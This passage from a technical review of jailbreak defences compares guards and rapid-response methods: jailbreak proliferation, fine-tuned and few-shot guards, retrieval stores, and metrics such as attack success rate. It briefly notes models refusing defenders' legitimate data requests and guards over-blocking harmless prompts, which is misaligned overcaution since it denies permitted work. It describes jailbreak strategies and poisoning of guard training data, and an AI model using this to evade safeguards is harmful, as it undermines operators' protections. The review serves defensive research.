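Neither collection is quite right for a few-shot benchmark, because both mostly test alarming words and topics, while a guard that has just learned from a jailbreak may start blocking harmless prompts that share its form. In the bookshop example, the useful near-miss prompt was a crossword about garden birds. For RapidResponseBench, a builder would want harmless coded messages, harmless role play, and long prompts full of harmless examples. WildChat may contain a few of these, but probably too few to affect the average. The builder should write some for each attack strategy and report their refusal rates separately, because a guard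 that blocks every coded message will do very well on Cipher even though it also refuses the harmless ones.

### Comparing defences at the same operating point

Most guards score each prompt and block it if the score is above a chosen threshold, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold reduces the ASR but wrongly blocks more prompts, so a developer can publish almost any ASR by choosing a suitable threshold. These invented results for two guards show how misleading that can be.

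| Share of harmless prompts that the guard blocks | Attacks that guard A misses | Attacks that guard B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 20% |
| 1% | 11% | 12% |
| 5% | 4% | 9% |

If A's developer published the result from the last row and B's developer published the one from the first, A would appear to miss a fifth as many attacks as B. When both are compared at the same operating point, they are nearly equal in the middle row and B is better in the first. An operator with a million prompts a day would probably prefer B, because wrongly blocking 5% of them would mean about 50,000 errors daily.

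Peng and colleagues handled this for the retrained guard by setting its threshold so that the system refused as many harmless training prompts as before the repair. They also plotted its ASR at a range of refusal rates. Not all of their other defences had a threshold to adjust. The text-matching filter, for example, blocks a prompt if any of its rules matches. The five defences therefore had different benign refusal rates. This doesn't undermine the retrained guard's lead, since it had both the lowest ASR and the smallest increase in refusals. To compare it fairly with a filter that refuses more, a tester could lower the guard's threshold until the two refusal rates match.

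### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

Papers also differ in what they count as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from sampling 392 answers to each request and judging the one that looked most harmful, while the 31% came from judging a single answer per request.

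If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. Without using any jailbreak, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests from an older Llama model. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts per request. The comparison is approximate because the judges weren't identical, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

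Counting repeated attempts is reasonable if the tester says so, because real attackers try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding after a repair, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But that 64% isn't comparable with another paper's single-attempt rate.

Many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful either. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that only one clearly did, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A benchmark for defences that includes such requests counts a sensible answer as a successful attack and credits a guard for an unnecessary refusal.

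Judges cause a further difficulty. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are both truly jailbroken half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. A repair that changes how a model refuses could shift the judge's errors in the same way, so part of a measured improvement might come from the judge.

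A defender comparing two protocols should run both on the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Even then, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack.

### Damage to the model, forgetting and delay

Retraining a model can reduce the quality of its answers, while an input guard can't worsen the answers it allows because it doesn't change the model's weights. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), which uses AI agents to design safety training, reports that training Llama-3.1-8B with settings tuned for a Qwen model cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. Measuring only the ASR could make such damage look like progress, because a model that reasons badly may also be less able to give harmful help.

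Measuring forgetting requires a series of repairs. If attack 1 succeeds 2% of the time after the repair that targets it and 15% of the time after the third repair, the model or guard has lost 13 percentage points of protection against that attack. The benchmarks that present attacks over time can measure this, but RapidResponseBench can't, because the defender repairs the system against all six strategies at once.

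In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues measure added delay as the average response time with a guard minus the time without it, and measure added memory the same way. Most of the guards they tested added no more than about half a second on harmless prompts. On attacks, some input guards made the system faster, because the model doesn't write an answer to a blocked prompt. Delay is therefore most informative on harmless prompts that the guard allows. A few-shot benchmark should also record how much a repair costs and how long it takes, since a jailbreak keeps working until the operator installs the repair.

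### What a broad evaluation of guards found

Wang and colleagues combined several of these measures to evaluate guards on security, efficiency and utility. They tested nine guards, some in both input and output versions, against nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. For security they measured the ASR and the share of attacks that got past the guard, for efficiency the delay and memory use, and for utility the share of harmless prompts that the guard blocked. The harmless prompts were 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. None of the guards adapted to the attacks, so the results are a baseline for defences before any repair.

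Without a guard, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. The best guard, an input version of GuardReasoner that reasons about a prompt before deciding, reduced this to 13.5%. The average stayed that high mostly because of X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan and adjust a long conversation. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and 92% with GuardReasoner. Over the other eight attacks, the average fell from about 15% to under 4%. SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to the prompt, raised the overall average to 30.3%, largely because another multi-turn attack succeeded far more often with it.

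The share of attacks that pass the guard can differ widely from the attack success rate (ASR). Prompt Guard, a small classifier, let 59.7% of attacks through, but the ASR was only 16.3% because Llama-3-8B refused most of the attacks that reached it. An operator who put Prompt Guard in front of a model that refuses less often could not expect the same ASR.

Guards that stopped more attacks often blocked more harmless prompts too. The highest false-positive rate on ordinary instructions was 8.3%, but one version of SelfDefend, which uses a language model to look for harmful parts of a prompt, blocked 22.1% of the near misses. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the near misses when it read only the prompt, but fewer than 5% when it also read the answer.

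To rank the guards, Wang and colleagues rescaled each of the five measures so that the best guard scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then took the average. Prompt Guard came first with 0.83, despite letting through more than half of the attacks, because it was fast and needed almost no memory. The input version of GuardReasoner came last with 0.51, despite having the lowest ASR. Two of the five measures concern efficiency and only one concerns harmless prompts, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of measures. Adding a very slow guard to the test could also change the ranking, since the other guards' delay scores would all move closer to 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that no guard is best in every respect and that the right choice depends on the operator's needs.

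### Combining the scores

A more stable scale measures each system against its own starting point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that design safety training, use the closed fraction:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

The baseline is the original system's score and the optimum is the best possible score. A closed fraction of 1 means that the repair reached the optimum, 0 means that it changed nothing, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. For attacks, the score can be the share that fail. If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 4%, the closed fraction is $(0.96-0.60)/(1-0.60) = 0.9$, which equals the relative reduction in ASR.

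Suppose a repair has closed fractions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 against three strategies. The arithmetic mean is 0.60, which looks fairly good even though the third strategy works almost as well as before. The geometric mean is $(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3}$, or about 0.42. If the third fraction were zero, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.57, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the geometric mean so that their agents could not earn a high score by improving on some tests and neglecting the rest.

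The geometric mean is too sensitive to small changes near zero. Doubling a closed fraction from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the mean by the same factor as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8, though the first change could easily be noise. The geometric mean would also work badly with Wang and colleagues' rescaled scores, because the worst guard on any measure would get zero overall, even if it was only slightly worse than the others.

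Closed fractions don't suit measures the defender only wants to keep steady. If a system refuses 1% of harmless prompts before a repair and 2% after it, the closed fraction is −1, although many operators would accept the change. Including that value in a geometric mean would reduce the score of an otherwise excellent repair to zero.

A Pareto frontier compares systems without combining the measures. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Only two models in Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results are on it. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of the harmless prompts and never gave harmful help, while Mistral-7B refused only 0.04% but gave harmful help on 13.8% of the harmful prompts. Operators with different needs can use the frontier to choose from the same results, and it rules out systems that nobody should prefer. But being on the frontier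 doesn't make a system acceptable, as Mistral-7B shows, and with nine measures almost every system might be on it.

Pass/fail limits rule out unacceptable systems. Zhang, Sleight and Benton required a failure rate below 5% on harmful prompts and a loss of no more than one percentage point on capability tests, and then looked for the fewest wrong refusals. A defender can't make up for a badly damaged model by blocking a few more attacks under such limits. But somebody has to choose the limits, and a system that narrowly misses one is rejected along with those that miss it by a wide margin.

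A limit on capability loss can also miss large drops if the test behind it is small. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected a trained model if its confidence interval (the range of plausible true scores) on any capability test fell entirely below the original model's. All ten of their chosen models passed, but all ten had become worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a model failed only if its score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't prove that capability is unchanged.

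For a few-shot benchmark, it seems best to set limits on what a repair should preserve: answers to ordinary and near-miss prompts, capability, protection against older attacks, and speed. The tester can then compare the protocols that pass by their closed fractions for each strategy, using the geometric mean if a single ranking is needed. The limits need to be tight enough to matter, and the test needs enough prompts to check them. An operator who can tolerate wrongly blocking only one harmless prompt in a thousand learns little from a test with 200 harmless prompts, because a guard that blocks five times too many would still be expected to block only one of them.

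## Turning a few examples into a guard

One example of a new jailbreak is far too little data to train a classifier, so all five protocols that Peng and colleagues tested on RapidResponseBench start by generating more. A language model reads an observed example and writes new attacks in the same style about other harmful topics, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. Anna did the same in the bookshop when she had a model write two hundred crossword requests for the endings of other novels.

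### From one jailbreak to a thousand

Proliferation is a kind of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set by adding altered copies of its examples. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so an image classifier can learn from both versions. With jailbreaks, the defender hopes a language model can infer the transformation $T$ from a single attack $T(P_0)$ and then write $T(P_1)$, $T(P_2)$ and so on for other harmful requests. The defender adds all of these to the training data as attacks, without ever having to work out what $T$ is.

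Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B for this and made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. The model first summarises the strategy behind the example and then writes the new attack. If the example is a conversation, the model writes a whole conversation. If that example is too long for the model to read, the researchers cut messages from the beginning until it fits. Automated red-teaming also uses language models to write attacks, but it is meant to find new kinds of attack, whereas proliferation should stay close to one that has already worked.

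The model works from one example at a time, because the defender doesn't know which examples belong to the same strategy. The total stays at 1,000 attempts per strategy however many examples there are, so 25 examples yield an average of 40 attempts each.

The benchmark supplies the same number of examples of every strategy, which keeps the training data balanced. A live operator's reports probably wouldn't be balanced. If 90 of 100 reports involved one popular jailbreak and the operator generated the same number of copies from each report, 90% of the training attacks would imitate that jailbreak, while a strategy reported once would account for 1%.

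### When a copy stops being an attack

Unlike a mirrored photo of a cat, which still shows a cat, a jailbreak variant written by a model may no longer contain a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found many such failures. In one, the model was supposed to write a Skeleton Key attack to get instructions for making a weapon. It kept the original attack's framing but replaced the weapon with a device that warns neighbours of an emergency. In another, the model produced a coded message that decodes to a muddled question about secure access to a network.

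The training sets contain about 1,000 attacks per strategy, which is also the number of attempts, so the researchers seem to have kept the failed attempts and labelled them as attacks. How much this matters depends on what the copy has lost, as in the bookshop crossword example.

| What the copy keeps | Bookshop example | Is "attack" the right label? | What a guard may learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
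| Form and harm | A crossword asking for another novel's ending | Yes | To block the new jailbreak |
| Harm only | A plain request for the ending | Yes | Little about the new jailbreak |
| Form only | A crossword asking where a novel is set | No | To block harmless crosswords |

A copy can also be about a different harm from the original. One that Peng and colleagues present as faithful was supposed to be about identity theft but is about self-harm. This does little damage, since the label is still correct.

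The main problem is copies that keep an attack's form but not its harmful request. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 Cipher copies are harmless messages in code. The guard is then trained on 200 harmless coded messages labelled as attacks and, if WildChat contains hardly any coded messages, almost none labelled as harmless. The easiest rule for it to learn is to block every coded message. RapidResponseBench would hardly penalise this, so these copies might even improve the guard's score.

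A defender could have a second model check that each copy still asks for something harmful. They could also write harmless prompts in the same form, as Ben did with his ordinary crosswords. Peng and colleagues describe neither step.

### Five ways to use the same data

Each protocol starts with the observed examples, their copies and a collection of harmless WildChat prompts.

One protocol builds a filter from regular expressions, which are short formulas describing patterns of characters. In the bookshop, an expression might match any message in which "crossword" comes shortly before "ending". Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes one expression for each observed example and each copy. A program checks that the expression runs properly, matches the attack it was written for, and matches none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. If a check fails, the program reports the problem to Claude, which has up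 to five tries. The filter combines all the expressions that pass and blocks a prompt if any of them matches.

The filter can end up with thousands of expressions, and their errors add up. If 6,000 expressions each matched one harmless prompt in a million, together they could block up to 0.6% of harmless prompts. Checking each expression against a few thousand harmless prompts would rarely reveal an error that uncommon.

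The second protocol fine-tunes Llama Guard 2, the guard that already protects the system, on about 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. (For GPT-4o there are about 5,000 of each, because many-shot attacks never worked on it.) The guard trains on this set once, in batches of 32, for about 375 small updates.

Peng and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it was and learns a small correction:

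$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ is $d \times d$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$. The researchers set $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$, so $BA$ is multiplied by four. For $d = 4{,}096$, training adjusts $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

Last, the researchers adjust the fine-tuned guard's threshold until the repaired system refuses harmless training prompts at the same rate as the original system. If the original refused 60 of the 6,000 prompts, the repaired system would also refuse 60.

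The third protocol is much simpler. A small embedding model turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $v(x)$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression then estimates the probability that the prompt is an attack:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v(x)+b)}}.$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the attacks from the harmless prompts, and the embedding model doesn't change. Peng and colleagues make each harmless prompt count five times as much as an attack. With equal numbers of each, the classifier learns as if harmless prompts were five times as common, so it needs stronger evidence to give a prompt a high probability of being an attack.

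In the fourth protocol, the few-shot guard, Llama Guard 2 keeps its original weights and gets examples in its prompt. The system stores the embeddings of all the observed examples and copies. For each incoming prompt $x$, it finds the five stored attacks $a$ with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\frac{v(x)\cdot v(a)}{\lVert v(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(a)\rVert},$$

and shows them to the guard along with the prompt. An operator can add a new attack simply by storing it. However, all five examples are attacks even when the incoming prompt is harmless. A customer who asked for a crossword about garden birds would probably have the question judged next to five crossword attacks, with no example of an acceptable crossword. Later defences, covered in the next section, retrieve examples in more elaborate ways.

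The fifth protocol adds a defensive suffix to prompts instead of blocking them. For each observed example and each copy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a suffix, a short text that reminds the protected model of its principles. A program adds the suffix to the attack and to a similar harmless prompt, then runs both through the protected model, which should refuse the attack and answer the harmless prompt. Claude again has up to five tries to write a suffix that passes. When a new prompt arrives, the system adds a suffix written for a similar attack and leaves the protected model to answer or refuse.

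A suffix that works on GPT-4o may therefore fail on Mistral-7B, whereas the other four protocols can block a prompt without running the protected model. Producing the suffixes and regular expressions could also take 30,000 requests to Claude, since there are 6,000 attacks with up to five tries each.

### Results after one example of each strategy

The fine-tuned guard achieved the reductions given in the previous section, 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% out of distribution. It had the lowest ASR of the five protocols on both tests and raised the benign refusal rate the least.

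The text-matching filter also did well in distribution but, as expected, dropped more sharply on the variants, because an expression that matches one code need not match another. The embedding classifier also did much worse on the variants. The few-shot guard's performance fell less, perhaps because, like the fine-tuned guard, it uses a language model that already had some training in recognising harmful requests.

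The defensive suffix sometimes did better on the variants than on the original attacks, possibly because a general reminder can work even if the attack looks unfamiliar. Every protocol reduced the out-of-distribution attack success rate to some extent, and results generally improved with more examples.

These figures are averages over three target models and six strategies. Peng and colleagues also chart the results separately for each model and each strategy, which matters because a low average can hide a serious failure. For example, the fine-tuned guard's ASR averaged about 1.3% over both tests, which together cover 34 combinations of model, strategy and test, excluding many-shot on GPT-4o. The average would be the same if the guard stopped every attack in 33 of those combinations but 44% of attacks succeeded in the other.

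Differences between target models are harder to interpret than differences between strategies. PAIR and Crescendo adjust their prompts to the model under attack, so the guard in front of GPT-4o faces different prompts from the guard in front of Mistral-7B. The models also refuse different shares of the attacks that get past the guard, so the attack success rate alone doesn't show how well each guard learned.

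The averages also allow a rough estimate of the original ASR. If the ASR before the repair was the same on both tests, the fine-tuned guard left 0.4% of it on the in-distribution test and 6.4% on the other, or 3.4% on average. The average ASR after the repair was about 1.3%, so the original must have been roughly 38%. The in-distribution ASR after the repair would then be about 0.15%, or two or three successes in some 1,700 attacks. The guard worked very well on this test, but with so few successes the reduction could easily have been 99.3% or 99.8% instead of 99.6%.

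### More copies or a better model to write them

To measure how much proliferation contributed, Peng and colleagues varied the number of attempts per strategy from zero to 1,000, with one observed example of each strategy. When they had fewer attacks, they repeated them to keep the training set the same size, so the guard trained for equally long in every run and only the variety of the attacks changed.

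Averaged over the two tests, the fine-tuned guard's ASR fell from 12% without copies to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts. If the original ASR was near 38%, the repeated examples alone removed about two-thirds of it, and the copies removed most of the rest. The run without copies may slightly understate how well the guard can do without them, though, because training on the same six prompts a thousand times each could make it memorise them. A shorter training run might have done better.

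More attempts roughly halved the ASR of the text-matching filter and the embedding classifier, but hardly helped the defensive suffix. Without copies, the suffix did better than both the fine-tuned guard and the text-matching filter. The published ranking therefore applies to a defender who can generate a thousand attacks per strategy. The suffix could be the better choice for a defender who can't, perhaps because every available model refuses to write them.

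The quality of the generating model mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest reduced the fine-tuned guard's ASR by about 40%, although some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Stronger models barely improved the other protocols.

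A high score on a knowledge test such as MMLU may be the wrong basis for choosing a model to write the copies. The researchers suggest that other factors also matter, including how varied the copies are, how readily the model agrees to write them, and how closely it resembles the model that wrote the original attacks. A strong model that often refuses could produce worse training data than a weaker one that follows the instructions. The share of copies that are faithful would probably be a better guide than MMLU, and a defender could measure it on a small sample before generating thousands.

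### Would the ranking survive a fairer test?

Peng and colleagues describe this kind of calibration only for the fine-tuned guard. The other protocols limit wrong refusals in different ways, or not at all.

| Protocol | How it limits wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| Text-matching filter | Discards expressions that match a known harmless prompt |
| Fine-tuned guard | Sets the threshold to match the old refusal rate |
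| Embedding classifier | Gives harmless prompts five times the weight |
| Few-shot guard | No adjustment described |
| Defensive suffix | Tests each suffix on a similar harmless prompt |

The resulting differences in refusal rate don't cast doubt on the fine-tuned guard's lead, for the reason given in the previous section, but they make the order of the other four less certain. For example, the embedding classifier might rank higher or lower if its threshold were set as carefully as the fine-tuned guard's.

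All five defences could run at a common operating point. The embedding classifier already gives a probability, and the few-shot guard can too, because Llama Guard 2 is a language model that assigns a probability to the answer "unsafe". A tester could adjust the text-matching filter by removing the expressions that most often match a new set of harmless prompts. The system could add the suffix only when a prompt resembles a stored attack closely enough.

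Even the fine-tuned guard's threshold has a weakness, because the researchers set it on the harmless prompts they used for training. The guard has learned to give those prompts low scores, so new harmless prompts will tend to score slightly higher and more of them will exceed the threshold. This may partly explain why it refused slightly more prompts on the test despite the calibration. Setting the threshold on harmless prompts kept out of training would fix this.

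A more serious objection is that the harmless prompts all come from WildChat, while the attacks are all AdvBench requests that programs and language models have turned into jailbreaks. The two sets therefore differ in much more than intent. People chatting with ChatGPT make typing mistakes, switch languages and leave sentences unfinished, while a language model usually writes tidy prose. A guard could do well on both the ASR and the benign refusal rate partly by recognising whether a person wrote the prompt.

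Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that fine-tuning probably adapted Llama Guard 2 to WildChat. They are discussing refusals, but the same shortcut could also lower the ASR and affect the ranking. Fine-tuning and logistic regression both adjust weights to separate WildChat from the attacks, while the few-shot guard's weights never change. The fine-tuned guard might therefore lose some of its lead over the few-shot guard if the harmless prompts came from another source.

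| Part of the test | Peng and colleagues | A fairer re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless training prompts | WildChat | Several sources, including harmless prompts from the model that writes the attacks |
| Thresholds | Fine-tuned guard only, using training prompts | All five protocols, using prompts kept out of training |
| Refusal test | WildChat | A source absent from training, plus near-miss prompts for each strategy |
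| Generated attacks | Apparently all attempts | The same checked copies for every protocol |

The harmless prompts written by a language model are the most important addition, because a guard can no longer separate attacks from harmless prompts by style if the same model writes both. The near-miss prompts would show whether the guard had learned to block every coded message or role play. A tester could also run the protocols with and without the checked copies to see how much unfaithful copies affect refusals.

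The re-run would also need many more harmless prompts. If a tester compares the protocols at a refusal rate of 0.1% and sets thresholds with 6,000 harmless prompts, each threshold depends on only six of them. Chance alone could then make two protocols with the same nominal refusal rate refuse noticeably different shares of harmless prompts in use.

The fine-tuned guard would probably still rank first on new attacks of the same form, because its ASR on them is already close to zero. Its low refusal rate is the result most likely to change.

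### What has happened on newer guards

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, lists newer guards, including Meta's Llama Guard 4. According to the same list, the first Llama Guard, from 2023, learned from 13,997 examples, while a version of Qwen3Guard from 2025 learned from 1.19 million. Peng and colleagues used 12,000 prompts for a single repair, nearly as many as the first Llama Guard learned from. A guard trained on as much data as Qwen3Guard may already block many of the benchmark's attacks, which would leave a repair less to improve.

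More recent work still finds that guards struggle with disguised requests. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), the two best existing guards blocked 82% and 77% of undisguised harmful prompts, but these rates fell by 24% and 37% when jailbreaks disguised the prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) criticises classifiers for their limited training data and poor performance on new jailbreaks. Newer guards may need fewer repairs, but they still need some.

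*DARWIN* (2026) extends training on generated attacks by continuously training a guard on new attacks from a separate, evolving system, so it belongs with the tests of repeated updates. The guard caught an average of 95% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any guard it was compared with. That figure covers only harmful prompts. It also doesn't measure how well a guard learns from one or two observed examples, because the guard trained on a continuing supply of generated attacks.

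*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 on generated copies of PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo attacks, with 3,000 WildChat prompts as harmless examples. Gemini 2.5 and 3 models wrote the copies because GPT and Claude models refused. The researchers also report that Anthropic uses rapid response in the safeguards it introduced for its more capable models in 2025.

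They mainly wanted to show that attackers can corrupt such a guard by slipping doctored jailbreaks into its observed examples, so an operator should check reports before generating copies from them. But they also tested the guard without interference, and it wrongly blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless prompts in four collections. Two of these came from WildChat, one from LMSYS-Chat (another set of real conversations with chatbots) and one from XSTest's near-miss prompts. The guard also blocked almost no exam questions, whether in plain text or in formats such as JSON and HTML.

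This is some evidence against the worry about WildChat. If the guard had learned to accept only prompts that resemble WildChat messages, it would probably have blocked many of the exam questions. It's still unclear whether it would accept harmless prompts that share a form with the attacks, since none of the collections focuses on coded messages or role play. And 3.2% is still a high rate for a busy service. Huang and colleagues don't say they adjusted the threshold to reach a fixed refusal rate, so a stricter calibration might lower this rate but miss more attacks.

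Their experiment also gave the guard far more observed examples to learn from, with 300 of each strategy. The Gemini models turned these into about 3,000 attacks, or roughly three copies per example, whereas Peng and colleagues generated up to 1,000 attempts from a single example. With 300 real jailbreaks per strategy, the guard depends much less on how well a model can imitate any one of them, so the low false-positive rates on Llama Guard 4 may not carry over to a repair based on one example.

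## Putting the examples in the prompt or in a memory

A defender can also store the examples as text without changing any of the model's weights. For each new prompt, the system looks up similar examples and either shows them to a model or checks the prompt against them. Peng and colleagues tried this with the few-shot guard and the defensive suffix. A3 also has an in-context variant, covered later with the other search agents.

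Storing an example takes minutes, while retraining can take hours. If a report turns out to be fake, the operator can delete the stored example, whereas removing its effect from a retrained guard may mean returning to an older version and repeating every repair since. A company that rents a closed model can also add examples to the prompt without access to the model's weights. It could instead put a retrained guard in front of the model, so this is mainly an advantage over retraining the model itself. The drawback of using stored examples is that the system does extra work on every message, including harmless ones.

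*RePD* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2024) stores templates of known jailbreaks and uses them to separate the harmful request from its disguise. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) also uses a database of known attacks to infer what the user is really asking for.

### Adding refusals to a pool

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the protected model examples of refusals. Its method, Safety Context Retrieval (SCR), starts with a pool of 50,000 undisguised harmful requests, each with a refusal. When somebody reports a new attack, the defender applies the attack's transformation $T$ to other harmful requests. Each disguised request $T(P)$ is added to the pool with a safe model's refusal of the plain request $P$. These refusals are easy to get because most models already refuse $P$.

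For each incoming prompt, an embedding model finds the four most similar requests in the pool. The system puts these requests and their refusals before the prompt, and the protected model then answers or refuses.

This procedure assumes that the defender can apply $T$ at will, which someone with a single bug report usually can't. In the experiments, the pool received 100 examples of each new attack, whereas Peng and colleagues gave their defenders at most 25. A defender with one example would have to generate copies first. Fewer than 100 might be enough, though, because retrieval found the right kind of attack almost every time once the pool held 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key.

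The researchers tested three attacks that were not in the starting pool, with 100 test prompts for each attack. They ran the tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the table gives ASRs averaged over the three models.

| New attack | No defence | Same refusals for every prompt | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
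| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

SCR helped least with Skeleton Key on Qwen2.5, where the ASR fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%. Retrieval was probably not the problem, since it reliably found Skeleton Key examples. The model seems to have complied with about a third of Skeleton Key attacks even when given four examples of refused ones.

The table doesn't show how much the 100 added examples contributed, because Chen and colleagues don't report the ASR for these attacks with only the starting pool. That pool may also have helped. It apparently contained no PAIR attacks, yet SCR cut PAIR's average ASR from 33.3% to 15.9%, which is in effect a result on an unseen strategy.

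Average scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the researchers didn't test near-miss prompts. Like the few-shot guard, SCR retrieves only harmful examples, so the model reads four refusals before every harmless question.

SCR also increased the time needed to answer one set of questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds. Retrieval accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase, and processing longer prompts accounted for most of the rest. GPU memory use nearly doubled because the embedding model is about as large as the model it helps protect.

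### Three stores with automatic updates

SCR needs someone to identify each new attack. *GuardrailAgent* describes a guard that collects many of its own examples. One language-model agent checks prompts and another checks answers, using three stores.

| Store | Starting contents | Use | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 2,400 jailbreak prompts | Compare with the incoming prompt | Public datasets, and attacks caught only in the answer |
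| Attack descriptions | Summaries of 30 research papers | Check whether the prompt fits a known strategy | New papers |
| Responses | About 900 answers to jailbreaks | Compare with the model's answer | Public datasets |

The operator decides how often the system searches for new datasets and papers, for example every week. The system ranks datasets by likes and downloads, and no person checks the entries, so the stores are open to the kind of doctored jailbreaks that Huang and colleagues used against a retrained guard.

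Unchecked entries can cause wrong refusals even without an attacker. GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One blocked prompt asked for a debugging exercise for interns, and another asked for a one-day tour of Rome. Their closest matches in the prompt store were requests to act as a coding tutor and to plan a trip, and the parts printed in the paper look harmless. Both of these blocked prompts used role play, which appeared in only 100 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. If all 16 errors were among those 100, the refusal rate for harmless role play would be 16%.

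With its stores filled, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, an older open model, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. The two guards ran at different operating points, so part of that lead may come from GuardrailAgent blocking more readily. The 30 papers include those on PAIR and TAP (a related attack), and the prompt store contains PAIR attacks, so the result also doesn't measure detection of unseen strategies. Even so, GuardrailAgent detected only 75.6% of the PAIR attacks.

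The closest test of adaptation began with no stored prompts and no outside material. The prompt agent could learn only from attacks that the answer agent caught. Its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks, or roughly ten for each of the nine strategies if they were evenly mixed. It needed only a few examples to detect attacks that reuse a fixed script. PAIR and TAP attacks were much harder to detect because another model rewrites each prompt, so the prompts vary more.

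This is a learning curve for strategies that the guard has begun to see. A test on an unseen strategy would remove that strategy from all three stores, including the summary of its paper. It would also use new harmful requests, as RapidResponseBench does, because the nine strategies here all disguise the same 160 requests.

The feedback can also miss the attacks that would be most useful to add to the prompt store. Among jailbreaks that got a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, the fully stocked prompt agent missed 13.7%, and the answer agent caught only 15.9% of those missed attacks, so about five in six of them would never enter the store this way. *From static to adaptive* (2025) uses a similar loop but updates its memory after simulating the model's response.

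Every harmless message has to pass both agents, which takes about ten seconds and costs $0.009. A million messages a day would cost about $9,000.

### When added examples make things worse

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether sample exchanges always make a system prompt safer. They wrote a role-based prompt, which tells the model it is a safe assistant, and a task-based prompt, which tells it its task is to give safe answers. They added three exchanges to each, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. These examples stayed the same for every attack.

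The table shows the ASR with and without the refusals. The test applied six attacks to all 520 AdvBench requests, for a total of 3,120 prompts per model.

| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt with refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
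| Qwen-7B-Chat | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

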